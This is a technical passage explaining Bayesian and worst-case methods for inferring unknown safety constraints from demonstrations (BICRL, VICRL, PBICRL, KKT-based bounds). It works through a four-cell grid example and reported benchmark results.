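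BICRL infers a penalty $\lambda$ for violations alongside the vector. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls $\lambda$ a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per violation that turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. A finite penalty is useful when demonstrators make mistakes, because one careless step into a forbidden state only makes the true constraint set less probable, whereas a hard prohibition would give it a likelihood of zero.

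The survey gives the likelihood as a product over the steps of the demonstrations:

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C,\lambda)\ \propto\ \prod_{t}e^{\,Q_t(s_t,a_t)-V_t(s_t)}.$$

$Q$ and $V$ come from the same backward calculation that McPherson and colleagues use, with an extra term for steps into forbidden states. In the survey, this term is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of an indicator that is 1 for an allowed step and 0 for a forbidden one. This form can't be used to learn $\lambda$, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every positive $\lambda$ produces the same absolute prohibition. A learnable penalty has to be finite. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses a finite penalty, adding a fixed negative reward for each violation.

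In the small example, a finite penalty gives different probabilities from an infinite one. If each forbidden cell on a route adds a penalty of 2 units, it divides the route's weight by 9, and a visit to $r$ no longer proves that $r$ is allowed. The probability that $r$ is forbidden falls from 0.5 to 0.26 after one trip and to about 0.01 after ten. The probability that $p$ is forbidden rises to 0.92 after ten trips, well past two-thirds, because two forbidden cells on route 1 now deter the agent more than one does, and a long run of detours suggests a strong deterrent.

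Inferring the penalty jointly guards against reading too much into this. If the observer initially considers a penalty of 2 units and an infinite penalty equally likely, ten trips along route 2 make the infinite penalty about five times as probable as the 2-unit one. Under the infinite penalty, $p$ and $q$ are tied again.

The likelihood is a product over steps, so each step supplies evidence separately. The observer needs to know the state and the action, but not how the agent got there or where it went next. BICRL can therefore use partial trajectories and even disconnected state-action pairs, which Papadimitriou and colleagues list among its main advantages.

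### The sampling loop

BICRL draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves among the candidates and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. For a binary vector and a penalty, with a uniform prior, a loop of this kind runs as follows.

1. Start from any constraint vector and any penalty.
2. Propose a small change. Flip one state from allowed to forbidden or back, or shift the penalty by a random amount.
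3. Solve the MDP under the proposed constraint and penalty, and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. If the likelihood has risen, accept the change. If it has fallen, accept with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, and otherwise stay put. Record the current vector and penalty, then return to step 2.

In the hard-constraint example after one trip, if the sampler is at $\{p,s\}$, a proposal to allow $s$ lowers the likelihood from 1 to 3/4, so the sampler accepts it three times in four. After ten trips it accepts the same proposal 6% of the time. It moves freely from $\{p,s\}$ to $\{q,s\}$ by way of $\{p,q,s\}$, since all three have the same likelihood. In the long run each of the three sets appears in about a third of the samples. Step 3 is the slow part, because ten thousand rounds require solving ten thousand planning problems.

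The survey also describes BICRL as working in runs, with each run's posterior serving as the prior for the next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating as long as every run uses new demonstrations. Reusing the same demonstrations would count the same evidence again in each run. Ten runs on a single trip would raise $s$ from 0.567 to 0.947, the value that ten independent trips would justify.

BICRL can use its samples to compute a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable pair of constraint set and penalty, or the posterior mean, which averages each entry of the vector over all the samples. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. They also propose a hierarchical version that saves computation by inferring constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combining them. According to the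 survey, the evidence for BICRL comes mainly from discrete state spaces.

### What a list of cell probabilities leaves out

After ten trips, the posterior mean is 0.667 for both $p$ and $q$, 0 for $r$ and 0.947 for $s$. A planner that forbids every cell with a probability above 0.7 would forbid $s$, allow $p$ and $q$, and send the robot along route 1, the lowest-cost route. But the probability that route 1 is open is only about 4 in 10 million.

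Each number in the list is correct, but the list doesn't show that at least one of $p$ and $q$ is almost certainly forbidden. A planner that multiplied the cell probabilities as if they were independent would put the chance that both cells are allowed at $1/3\times1/3$, or 11%, which is about 250,000 times too high. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would close route 1 by forbidding both cells, but the probability that both are actually forbidden is one-third.

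The samples themselves don't have this problem, since each one is a complete constraint set. The information is lost only when the samples are averaged cell by cell. To find the risk of a route, the planner computes the share of samples in which the route crosses at least one forbidden cell. For route 1 that share is practically 100%.

The joint posterior also matters for active learning, in which the observer chooses what to find out next. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using the posterior this way. Suppose that after ten trips the observer learns that $p$ is allowed. In the joint posterior, the probability that $q$ is forbidden rises from 0.667 to almost 1, because something must be closing route 1. If the observer instead learns that $p$ is forbidden, the probability for $q$ drops to 0.5. With only the list of cell probabilities, it would stay at 0.667 in both cases.

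The list is enough when harm adds up cell by cell, like a fine for every forbidden cell crossed. The expected harm of a route is then the sum of its cell probabilities, regardless of how they are related, so 1.33 is the correct expected number of violations for route 1. The list is also enough for any question about a single cell. It is not enough when one violation is as bad as several and the route crosses more than one doubtful cell, which is usually the case with collisions.

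### Is the most probable set better than the average?

Researchers have argued about this choice in Bayesian reward inference, where the unknown is the reward function. The posterior mean is common, but Choi and Kim object to it in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because it averages over every reward function, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour would be a mistake. The mean can therefore be a reward function that doesn't explain the behaviour.

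Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent should always try to move right. Choi and Kim compute the posterior over the two end rewards from data in which the expert follows this policy. An agent optimising the posterior mean would choose the return action at the left end, while one optimising the MAP estimate would behave like the expert.

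The paper stresses that it centred the prior on the true rewards, which makes the failure look worse for the mean. But it also restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, and its normal priors have a standard deviation of 1, so they are nearly flat over that range. The restricted priors have means of about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right, while the true rewards are 0.1 and 1.

In Choi and Kim's grid-world tests, the MAP policy usually lost less value than the posterior-mean policy. With the correct prior, it lost less in all four settings where both methods ran, by margins from slight (0.45 against 0.54) to large (0.16 against 2.21). With a uniform prior, it lost less in three settings and more in the fourth (1.63 against 0.35).

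Using the posterior mean is also defensible, because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function. The best policy for the mean reward therefore earns the most on average over the posterior, though it may depart from the expert's behaviour.

Choi and Kim's objection is stronger for constraints. Rounding the posterior mean at 0.7 returns the set $\{s\}$, whose posterior probability after ten trips is about 3 in 10 million. An agent constrained only by $\{s\}$ would take route 1 three times in four, but the demonstrator never took it. The defence also fails, because a route either breaks a hard constraint or doesn't, and this doesn't average linearly over cells.

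MAP doesn't solve the problem, though. After ten trips, $\{p,s\}$, $\{q,s\}$ and $\{p,q,s\}$ tie at 32% each, and an algorithm that reports $\{p,s\}$ allows $q$, which is forbidden with probability two-thirds. After one trip, the same three sets are the most probable, with only 17% each. All three forbid $s$, although the probability that $s$ is forbidden is 0.567. With a uniform prior, maximum likelihood leaves the same ties. For a task with a route through two cells, the planner needs the joint posterior, because neither the MAP set nor the per-cell probabilities are enough.

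### Continuous states: one distribution per state-action pair

Listing every state is impossible when the states are positions and speeds. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case with variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. In their method, VICRL, each state-action pair has a feasibility $\phi$ between 0 and 1, and a neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over it:

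$$\phi(s,a)\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad[\alpha,\beta]=\log\bigl(1+e^{f(s,a)}\bigr).$$

Two parameters let the network represent confidence in its feasibility estimate, which the single output in Anwar and colleagues' network could not do. For example, Beta(50, 50) and Beta(0.1, 0.1) both have a mean of 0.5. Beta(50, 50) concentrates near 0.5, which represents confidence that the pair is half-feasible. Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts most of its probability near 0 and 1, which represents a pair that is either forbidden or allowed, with uncertainty about which.

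Training maximises the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal D\mid\phi)\bigr]-D_{KL}\bigl[q(\phi\mid\mathcal D)\,\|\,P(\phi)\bigr].$$

Here $q$ is the approximate posterior and $P(\phi)$ is the prior, also a Beta distribution. The first term favors feasibilities that make the demonstrations probable. The KL term keeps $q$ close to the prior, which replaces the sparsity penalty in earlier methods and limits the spread of the distributions. Raising this bound is equivalent to reducing the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, which can't be computed directly.

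To train on small batches, Liu and colleagues approximate the KL term with a sum of separate terms, one for each state-action pair in the dataset. Pairs that never appear in the data add nothing to this sum, so the prior affects them only indirectly, through the shared network, even though it should matter most for them.

Treating pairs separately also loses the relation between $p$ and $q$. Suppose we fit independent yes-or-no probabilities to the exact posterior of the four-cell example after ten trips, using the same direction of KL divergence. The best fit gives one cell a 99.9% chance of being forbidden and the other 50%, instead of two-thirds each, and which cell gets which is arbitrary. This happens because the divergence heavily penalizes any probability placed on outcomes that the posterior rules out. Two independent cells at two-thirds would put 11% on both being allowed, and the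 fit avoids this by making one cell almost certainly forbidden. VICRL's variables are continuous and share a network, so its numbers would differ, but separate Beta distributions can't express "at least one of these two is forbidden" either.

It is also unclear how much of the distribution the final policy uses. Liu and colleagues say that VICRL requires the agent to satisfy all the sampled constraints, and they attribute its cautious behaviour to this. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same line of work as returning the mean constraint as a point estimate. If an agent must obey every one of ten independent samples, a cell with a 5% chance of being forbidden is off limits about 40% of the time, and with a hundred samples it almost always is, so the agent would become more cautious as the number of samples grew. An agent that used only the mean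 would ignore the spread of the distribution.

### VICRL against point estimates

Liu and colleagues tested VICRL on five simulated robots, each with a limit on its position, and on two highway tasks built from recorded traffic, one with a speed limit of 40 m/s and the other with a minimum gap of 20 m. They trained expert agents that knew the true constraint, then gave recordings of the agents' routes to VICRL and three methods that learn a single constraint. The closest comparison is with MECL, the maximum-entropy method that Anwar and colleagues extended to continuous states, because both use the same likelihood. The rewards below include only what an agent earned before breaking the constraint.

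| Task | Violations, MECL | Violations, VICRL | Reward, MECL | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93.4 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 63.7 | 191 |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% | 2.15 | 4.60 |

VICRL's agents broke the constraint less often than MECL's on six of the seven tasks, and on five of those the difference was statistically significant. They earned more reward on five tasks. Modelling uncertainty didn't make these agents safe, though; the swimmer still violated its limit in 59% of runs.

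The results against the other two methods are less one-sided. GACL, which builds the constraint into the reward as a penalty, had fewer violations than VICRL on the swimmer and on both highway tasks. On the highway it did so by driving badly, with rewards of about −19 and −17. On the swimmer it also earned three times VICRL's reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that no algorithm consistently beats the others. When they added violations to the demonstrations, MECL, which gives a point estimate, was the most robust.

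These tests measure the resulting policy, which depends on more than the constraint. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes some of the field's poor results to the difficulty of nested optimisation and reports that a simpler procedure does as well or better on continuous-control benchmarks. Part of VICRL's lead over MECL may therefore come from smoother training rather than a better account of uncertainty. The benchmark also doesn't check whether pairs to which VICRL assigns a 10% probability of being forbidden are forbidden 10% of the time.

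### Learning from ranked routes

Papadimitriou and Brown avoid the repeated planning in step 3 of the loop by using routes that a person has sorted into groups, for example good, bad and very bad. Their method, preference-based Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (PBICRL), searches for penalties under which better groups earn more reward.

Each state has a list of features, such as whether it lies in a particular region. The reward of a state is

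$$r(s)=(\mathbf w_n+\mathbf c\circ\mathbf w_p)^{\top}\phi(s),$$

where $\mathbf w_n$ holds the known weights, $\mathbf w_p$ the unknown penalties and $\mathbf c$ a 0-or-1 indicator of whether each feature is a constraint. (The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\phi(s)$ is now the feature list.) The probability that a person prefers route $i$ to route $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar r_j}},$$

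where $\bar r$ is a route's average reward per step and $m$ is a margin. Without the margin this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between pairs. Papadimitriou and Brown point out that the standard model captures which route is better but not by how much. The margin fixes this by demanding a gap. Suppose the better route leads by 3 after multiplying by $\beta$. With no margin the preference has a probability of 95%, which leaves little to gain from a larger penalty. With a margin of 3 it has a probability of only 50%, so a larger penalty on the worse route would fit considerably better.

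Evaluating this formula takes a few sums over the recorded routes and no planning. At each step, the sampler flips an indicator or shifts a penalty and applies the same acceptance rule as before, and it returns the MAP penalties and indicators at the end. The rule compares only likelihoods, which amounts to a flat prior. While a feature's indicator is 0, its penalty has no effect on the likelihood, so the sampler accepts every change to it, and the penalty samples from those steps don't reflect the evidence.

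In one experiment, a point moves across a plane towards a target. The penalty is 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one, and the algorithm has to recover both penalties from routes in the three groups. Papadimitriou and Brown also tested PBICRL on a robot arm and on the simulated Half-Cheetah and Ant robots. Overall, they report that PBICRL infers constraints of varying severity more accurately than existing methods. Some of that accuracy comes from the person, who specifies the relative sizes of the gaps between groups. The method also requires examples of bad routes, which are expensive or dangerous to collect in many settings where constraints matter.

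Rankings would not separate $p$ from $q$ in the four-cell example, because the preference formula depends only on a route's total. Even if a person ranked route 1 below route 2 a thousand times, the rankings would give the sampler information about the sum of the two penalties, but not about how to divide it.

### Which methods keep whole constraint sets

A method can lose the joint posterior while it is learning, or only when it reports the result.

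| Method | What it infers a distribution over | What it reports or uses |
|---|---|---|
| BICRL | whole constraint sets, with a penalty | samples, MAP estimate or posterior mean |
| VICRL | each state-action pair separately | sampled or averaged feasibilities |
| PBICRL | indicators and penalties for all features together | MAP estimate |
| CBN-IRL | subgoals and local constraints together | most frequent sample |

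*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) introduces CBN-IRL, a method that splits a single demonstration into segments and samples a subgoal and a set of active constraints for each one. When a robot slides a clamp along a pipe, for example, a segment's constraints might keep the clamp aligned with the pipe at a fixed distance. The sampler works with combinations of goals, constraints and segment boundaries, so it captures how they depend on each other. Park and colleagues then plan with only the most frequent sample.

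PBICRL discards its samples in the same way. VICRL's distribution never includes the relations between pairs, so they can't be recovered from it. BICRL keeps these relations as long as the user works with the samples, but its hierarchical version may lose some. If $p$ and $q$ fall in different parts of the domain, inferring the constraints in each part separately could miss that only one of $p$ and $q$ needs to be forbidden.

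In their 2020 work on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues compute a belief over whole constraints, covering the possibly infinite set consistent with the demonstrations. They use it to plan routes that trade performance against the probability of satisfying the constraints. As the robot moves and gathers data, it updates the belief and plans again. A robot in the four-cell world that bumped into $p$ could then revise its belief about $q$.

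## Worst-case bounds: what every consistent constraint agrees on

An observer can also avoid probabilities by keeping every constraint set that fits the demonstrations and drawing only the conclusions that hold for all of them. This requires no prior beyond the observer's assumptions about the shape of the constraint. In 2018, Chou and colleagues showed how to compute these conclusions without listing every set.

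### Sampling the routes that the agent passed up

The method starts from the routes that have a lower objective value than the demonstration and meet every known constraint (the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal). These routes must therefore break the unknown constraint. On a small grid, an observer can list them all. For a car there are infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling.

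Hit-and-run treats a route as one point in a space with a coordinate for every state and control value at every time step. Routes with a lower cost than the demonstration fill a region of this space, and the demonstration lies on its edge. The sampler starts somewhere inside the region, picks a random direction, finds how far it can go before leaving the region, jumps to a random point on that line, and repeats. In the long run its samples spread evenly over the region. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the region is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the two ends of each line. In harder problems the line may leave and re-enter the region several times, so the sampler has to search along it by trial and error, and the samples take longer to spread out.

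No sampler finds every route that improves on the demonstration. Missing some loses information but doesn't make the result wrong, because each missing route only leaves out one condition. More constraint sets then stay consistent, and they have less in common.

### How to certify a cell

An integer program can find a consistent constraint set by assigning 0 or 1 to each cell so that every demonstrated cell is safe and every lower-cost route contains at least one forbidden cell. A single solution is only one of the consistent sets, so a cell it forbids may be safe in another. Chou and colleagues therefore force a cell to be safe and solve the program again. If there is no solution, every consistent set forbids that cell, so it is guaranteed unsafe. This takes one run for each unvisited cell, and the runs can be done in parallel.

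The four demonstrations cover 17 cells of the 5-by-5 grid, which leaves eight to check. The three constraint sets consistent with the demonstrations differ in only two of these, so the program certifies the other six as forbidden and leaves those two undetermined.

The check can also show that a cell is guaranteed safe, if no solution exists when that cell is forced to be forbidden. On a grid with no assumed shape for the forbidden region, this only ever returns the visited cells. Forbidding every unvisited cell always satisfies the conditions, because if a better route used only visited cells, it would be allowed, and the demonstrator would not have been optimal. A planner that stays within the inner bound can therefore recombine stretches of demonstrated routes, but it cannot enter a cell that no demonstrator entered.

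### The four-cell example

Suppose the demonstrator in the four-cell example is an exact optimiser and makes one trip along route 2. The trip implies $O(r)=0$. Route 1 has cost 1, less than route 2's cost of 2, so it must be forbidden, which requires $O(p)+O(q)\ge1$. Route 3 costs more than route 2, so it adds no condition. Six constraint sets satisfy these conditions: $\{p\}$, $\{q\}$ and $\{p,q\}$, each with or without $s$.

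| Question | Condition to add | Is there still a solution? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $r$ certainly allowed? | $O(r)=1$ | no | yes |
| Is $p$ certainly forbidden? | $O(p)=0$ | yes, forbid $q$ | no |
| Is $p$ certainly allowed? | $O(p)=1$ | yes | no |
| Is $s$ certainly forbidden? | $O(s)=0$ | yes | no |
| Is $s$ certainly allowed? | $O(s)=1$ | yes | no |
| Is $p$ or $q$ certainly forbidden? | $O(p)=O(q)=0$ | no | yes |

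The answers for $q$ are the same as for $p$, so the inner bound is $\{r\}$. The outer bound contains all four cells, because for each cell, at least one consistent set allows it. No single cell is guaranteed unsafe, even though it is certain that $p$ or $q$ is forbidden.

Both bounds would be unchanged if the observer had never heard of route 1. All eight subsets of $\{p,q,s\}$ would then be consistent, $r$ would still be the only cell guaranteed safe, and the other three would still be undetermined. Both bounds therefore omit the only interesting thing the observer has learned, that route 1 is closed, as did the list of cell probabilities.

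Further trips along route 2 add no information because they repeat the same conditions, but a different task can help. Suppose the lowest-cost route for a delivery crosses $p$ and no other doubtful cell. If the agent takes that route, $p$ is safe and $q$ becomes guaranteed unsafe. If it takes a detour, $p$ is guaranteed unsafe and $q$ stays undetermined.

### Demonstrators who are only nearly optimal

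Few demonstrators are exact optimisers. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the cost of the demonstration $\hat\xi$ is at most a factor $1+\delta$ above the cost of the best allowed route $\xi^*$:

$$c(\xi^*)\ \le\ c(\hat\xi)\ \le\ (1+\delta)\,c(\xi^*).$$

The best allowed route then costs at least $c(\hat\xi)/(1+\delta)$, so only routes cheaper than that are certain to break the constraint.

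If the demonstrator's cost in the example may be up to twice the optimum, then $\delta=1$ and the cutoff is $2/2=1$. Route 1 costs 1, which isn't below the cutoff, so it may be open. The conclusion about $p$ and $q$ no longer follows, and all eight sets are consistent again. With $\delta=0.99$ the cutoff is 1.005, and the conclusion is still certain. Raising $\delta$ from 0.99 to 1 therefore removes everything the observer had inferred, and the observer usually has to guess $\delta$.

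Repeated trips don't help either. A demonstrator who makes a hundred trips, each at twice the minimum cost, satisfies the assumption every time. Under the noisily optimal model, the same record would be overwhelming evidence that route 1 is closed.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a large $\delta$ may leave little to learn. For their test with human drivers, who steered a simulated car round a box and between trees, they used probabilities instead of strict guarantees. If a demonstration cost $c$, they treated any route costing less than $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe, and decreased the probability linearly from 1 at $0.9c$ to 0 at $c$. This test had the highest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some sampled routes would be mislabelled.

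### Only the edge of a forbidden region can be certified

Even with unlimited demonstrations, an observer can't certify most of a large forbidden region cell by cell. Chou and colleagues prove that an observer can learn that a state is guaranteed unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the boundary of the unsafe set, where $\Delta x$ is the greatest distance the system can move in one time step.

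The proof follows from the "at least one" condition. We can identify a particular state on a lower-cost route as forbidden only if all the route's other states are known to be safe. The state just before the forbidden one is then safe and at most one step, $\Delta x$, away, so the boundary lies between the two.

If a forbidden pond is 10 metres square and the agent moves at most 1 metre per step, only the outer 1-metre ring can be certified, or 36 of the 100 square metres. With steps of at most 10 centimetres, the certifiable area is less than 4 square metres. For a route in continuous time, it shrinks to the boundary.

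These are upper limits, and the observer often learns much less. When the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter variant, so it provides no evidence about its surroundings. Along a long straight edge of the forbidden region, every shorter route that enters the region has more than one point inside it, whatever the start and goal, so the program can't certify the cells there. The observer also has no alternative route to compare when the system's dynamics allow only one way to get from one state to another.

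In an example from Qadri and colleagues, a car is too close to a tree to stop, so every route through that state goes on to hit the tree. As with $p$ and $q$, the demonstrations show that at least one of the two states, being too close to stop or hitting the tree, is forbidden, but a cell-by-cell check would leave both undetermined.

### What discretisation does to the guarantee

Vehicles move continuously, so the observer has to convert their routes into cells. Chou and colleagues sample a route's position at a series of moments and list the cells that contain those points. This makes it possible to certify cells in the interior of the forbidden region as well as at its edge, but the guarantee then assumes that every cell is either wholly safe or wholly forbidden, and that the samples are frequent enough for each cell the route crosses to contain at least one.

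If the recorded points on a route are too far apart, the program can certify a safe cell as unsafe. Suppose a route with a lower objective value than the demonstration cuts the corner of a forbidden cell between two recorded points. All the recorded points lie in safe cells, and demonstrators have visited all but one of those cells. The program wrongly requires at least one of these cells to be forbidden, and it can meet that requirement only by forbidding the unvisited one.

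By a theorem, the wrongly certified cell can't be farther from the true forbidden region than the system could travel at top speed during that stretch of the route. The guaranteed unsafe set therefore lies within the true one padded by that distance. The padding can be very wide. None of the experiments enforced the condition on the moments. In one of them, the longest route lasted 14.1 seconds and the simulated car moved one unit of distance per second, so the theorem allows errors of up to about 14 units.

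Chou and colleagues say the bound is quite conservative in practice, though the program did certify a cluster of safe cells beside the car's obstacle as unsafe. A later demonstration through such a cell corrects the error, because the method then discards the lower-cost route that caused it. Until then, the error causes detours rather than collisions.

The safe side also has a limitation. In two of the experiments, the straight lines between successive points of some demonstrations cut through the forbidden region. Those models allowed this because they required only the points themselves to stay outside, but a physical robot following the points would have crossed the region.

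### How much the 2018 method recovered

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a U-shaped region with a simple point-like vehicle, on two polygons with a vehicle that has momentum, and on one polygon with a constant-speed car that has a limited turning rate. In all three tests, the set of guaranteed unsafe cells tended to be much smaller than the true region. For the U-shape, sampling the routes took 11.5 minutes and recovering the constraint took 3 minutes.

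Another version of the program, which looked for the consistent set in which neighbouring cells differ least, recovered the U-shaped region with no error. The researchers say that this version comes with no guarantee. Its preference for smooth regions improved accuracy here but would add error on a region that isn't smooth.

Constraints on a single quantity are much easier to infer. In a simulation of a robot crossing hilly terrain, the unknown rule was a maximum slope of 0.05, and the observer considered slopes from 0 to 0.15 in steps of 0.005. One demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly.

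### When the demonstrator is only locally optimal

A walker may always go left round a lake without having tried the shorter route on the right. An observer who assumes the walker found the best route overall will conclude that something blocks the right. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, by the same three researchers, avoids this mistake by requiring only local optimality, which means that no small change to the route lowers its cost without breaking a constraint.

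The method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown numbers that describe the constraint, such as the edges of a box, and let $g(\xi,\theta)\le0$ mean that route $\xi$ respects it. Leaving out the known constraints, the conditions are

$$\nabla c(\xi)+\lambda\,\nabla g(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad g(\xi,\theta)\le0,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,g(\xi,\theta)=0.$$

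On a straight stretch, shifting the path slightly doesn't shorten it, so $\nabla c$ is zero there and the equation holds with $\lambda=0$. The observer learns little from such a stretch. At a bend, moving the path inwards would shorten it, so $\nabla c$ isn't zero and a constraint has to balance it. The last condition allows $\lambda>0$ only where $g=0$, which is where the route touches the edge of the forbidden region. The observer can therefore infer a point on that edge from each unexplained bend.

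A mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no unknowns with continuous ones, searches for values of $\theta$ and $\lambda$ that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. The values of $\theta$ for which a solution exists form the consistent set $\mathcal F$. To classify a point, the observer adds the requirement that the point is forbidden, or that it is allowed, and checks whether a solution remains, as in the 2018 method. A related program finds the largest guaranteed-safe box around a point, where a motion planner can work. This approach needs no sampled routes, but it needs the equations of the dynamics, whereas the 2018 method can work with just a simulator.

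### Implied safe and implied unsafe sets

The proofs in the 2020 paper rest on two definitions. For any collection $\mathcal B$ of parameter values, the implied safe set contains the states that every member allows, and the implied unsafe set contains the states that every member forbids:

$$I_s(\mathcal B)=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal B}\{x: g(x,\theta)\le0\},\qquad I_{\neg s}(\mathcal B)=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal B}\{x: g(x,\theta)>0\}.$$

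When $\mathcal B=\mathcal F$, these are the guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe sets. Enlarging $\mathcal B$ can only shrink both, because more members have to agree.

If the true $\theta$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, anything that all members agree on is true, so the guarantees hold. For some types of constraint, the exact conditions are too hard to solve, so the method uses looser ones. These admit extra values of $\theta$, which makes the guaranteed sets smaller but keeps them correct. Uncertainty about the demonstrator's costs has the same effect. So does assuming local instead of global optimality, because a locally optimal route has fewer conditions to meet and the observer can therefore certify fewer unsafe states.

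Assuming local rather than global optimality can shrink the certified region to zero volume. In one two-dimensional example, the demonstrations curve round a box. An observer who assumes global optimality and knows that the obstacle is a box can certify part of its interior. Under local optimality, a horizontal line with no thickness explains the same demonstrations, so no volume can be certified. In another example with the same kind of box, the observer recovers the whole box under either assumption.

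The effect of uncertain costs depends on what behaviour the possible costs allow. One comparison used a cost function with 2 unknown weights, each between −5 and 5, and another with 20 unknown weights, all positive. With 20 weights the observer still recovered the constraint completely. With 2 weights the observer learned nothing, because negative weights allow for a demonstrator who likes long routes and might have curved round an empty field.

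### Fifteen and twenty-three unknown numbers

One test of the KKT method used a simulated robot arm that serves drinks. The unknown constraint had 15 parameters, covering the position of the bar and the cabinet, the tilt that would spill the drink, and a zone around the customer that the arm should avoid. With five human demonstrations in virtual reality and 17.2 seconds of computation, the method produced guaranteed safe and unsafe sets that matched the true ones. The method that samples routes with a lower objective value did not identify the bar top and the cabinet as unsafe.

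The guarantee doesn't cover this result because the human demonstrations were suboptimal. For such demonstrations, the program minimises the violation of the KKT conditions instead of requiring them to hold, and the paper notes that the relation between extra cost and violation of the conditions is generally unknown.

One test simulated a quadrotor carrying a delicate payload between buildings, with 23 unknown parameters and six computer-generated demonstrations. The KKT method had to allow for cost weights between 0.01 and 3, while the sampling method was given the true cost. The two did about equally well on simple limits such as angular velocity, but the sampling method struggled with the unsafe sets, because with so many unknown constraints it is rarely clear which ones a lower-cost route violates.

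The theorem that only a thin shell of a forbidden region can be certified does not apply to these results because they assume the region's shape. A few points on a box's edges determine the whole box, including its interior. The guarantee requires the observer to know the family of shapes exactly. When the number of boxes is unknown, the method starts with one and adds more until some combination fits the demonstrations, which is how it found the quadrotor's second building. But if the true region has more boxes than the smallest number that fits, it may lie outside $\mathcal F$, and the guarantees can fail.

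Any route that stays inside the guaranteed safe region is safe. When no such route exists, the paper proposes avoiding the guaranteed unsafe states, so that the route is at least not definitely unsafe. This fails in the four-cell example. No cell there is guaranteed unsafe, so route 1 passes the test, but all six consistent sets close it. A planner can avoid this error by using the program to search for a single consistent set that allows every cell on the route, a check that route 1 fails.

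### Feasible cost sets in Markov decision processes

Yue and colleagues apply the idea of a consistent set to learners who don't know how their actions affect the world. They describe a constraint by a cost for each state-action pair. A cost function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. For a hard constraint, their formula for the feasible costs reduces to

$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A^{r,\pi^E}(s,a),$$

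where the advantage $A^{r,\pi^E}(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert, and $\zeta$ is a non-negative scale factor. The cost is positive on each action that would have earned more than the expert's choice and zero everywhere else.

This set is much smaller than the set of all consistent constraints, because Yue and colleagues keep only the feasible cost functions that forbid as few pairs as possible. Under a hard constraint, its members all forbid the same pairs and differ only in the size of the costs. In the four-cell example, none of them forbids $s$, because route 3 is already worse than the expert's route. An observer who took their agreement as a guarantee would call $s$ safe, although three of the six consistent sets forbid it. Similarly, in two of four grid worlds in the experiments, the measure of overlap between the inferred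 and true constraints levelled off below its maximum, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route.

The theory also assumes richer data than recorded routes. The learner moves through the environment and, in each state it reaches, observes what the expert would do there. This could distinguish a constraint on $p$ from one on $q$. If only $q$ is forbidden, an expert placed in $p$ would refuse to go on to $q$, and if $p$ itself is forbidden, the expert has no acceptable action there. But the learner has to enter $p$ to observe this.

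The 2020 guarantees assume known dynamics and leave open how many observations the learner needs when it has to estimate the dynamics. Yue and colleagues call an estimated set correct if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every truly feasible cost function has an estimated one close to it and every estimated one has a truly feasible one close to it. ($\delta$ is now a probability of failure, and "close" means that the predicted total costs differ by at most $\varepsilon$.) The first requirement prevents the estimate from losing the truth, and the second stops it from becoming needlessly large. Their exploration algorithm BEAR sends the learner where the error bounds on the costs are widest. In the 2024 version of the paper, the number of samples it needs is at most

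$$n\ \le\ \tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\check\sigma^{2}\,S\,A}{(1-\gamma)^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}}\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Halving the error $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many samples. The factor $\check\sigma$ grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about a million. It also grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks, because an action that is barely better than the expert's is hard to tell from one that is barely worse.

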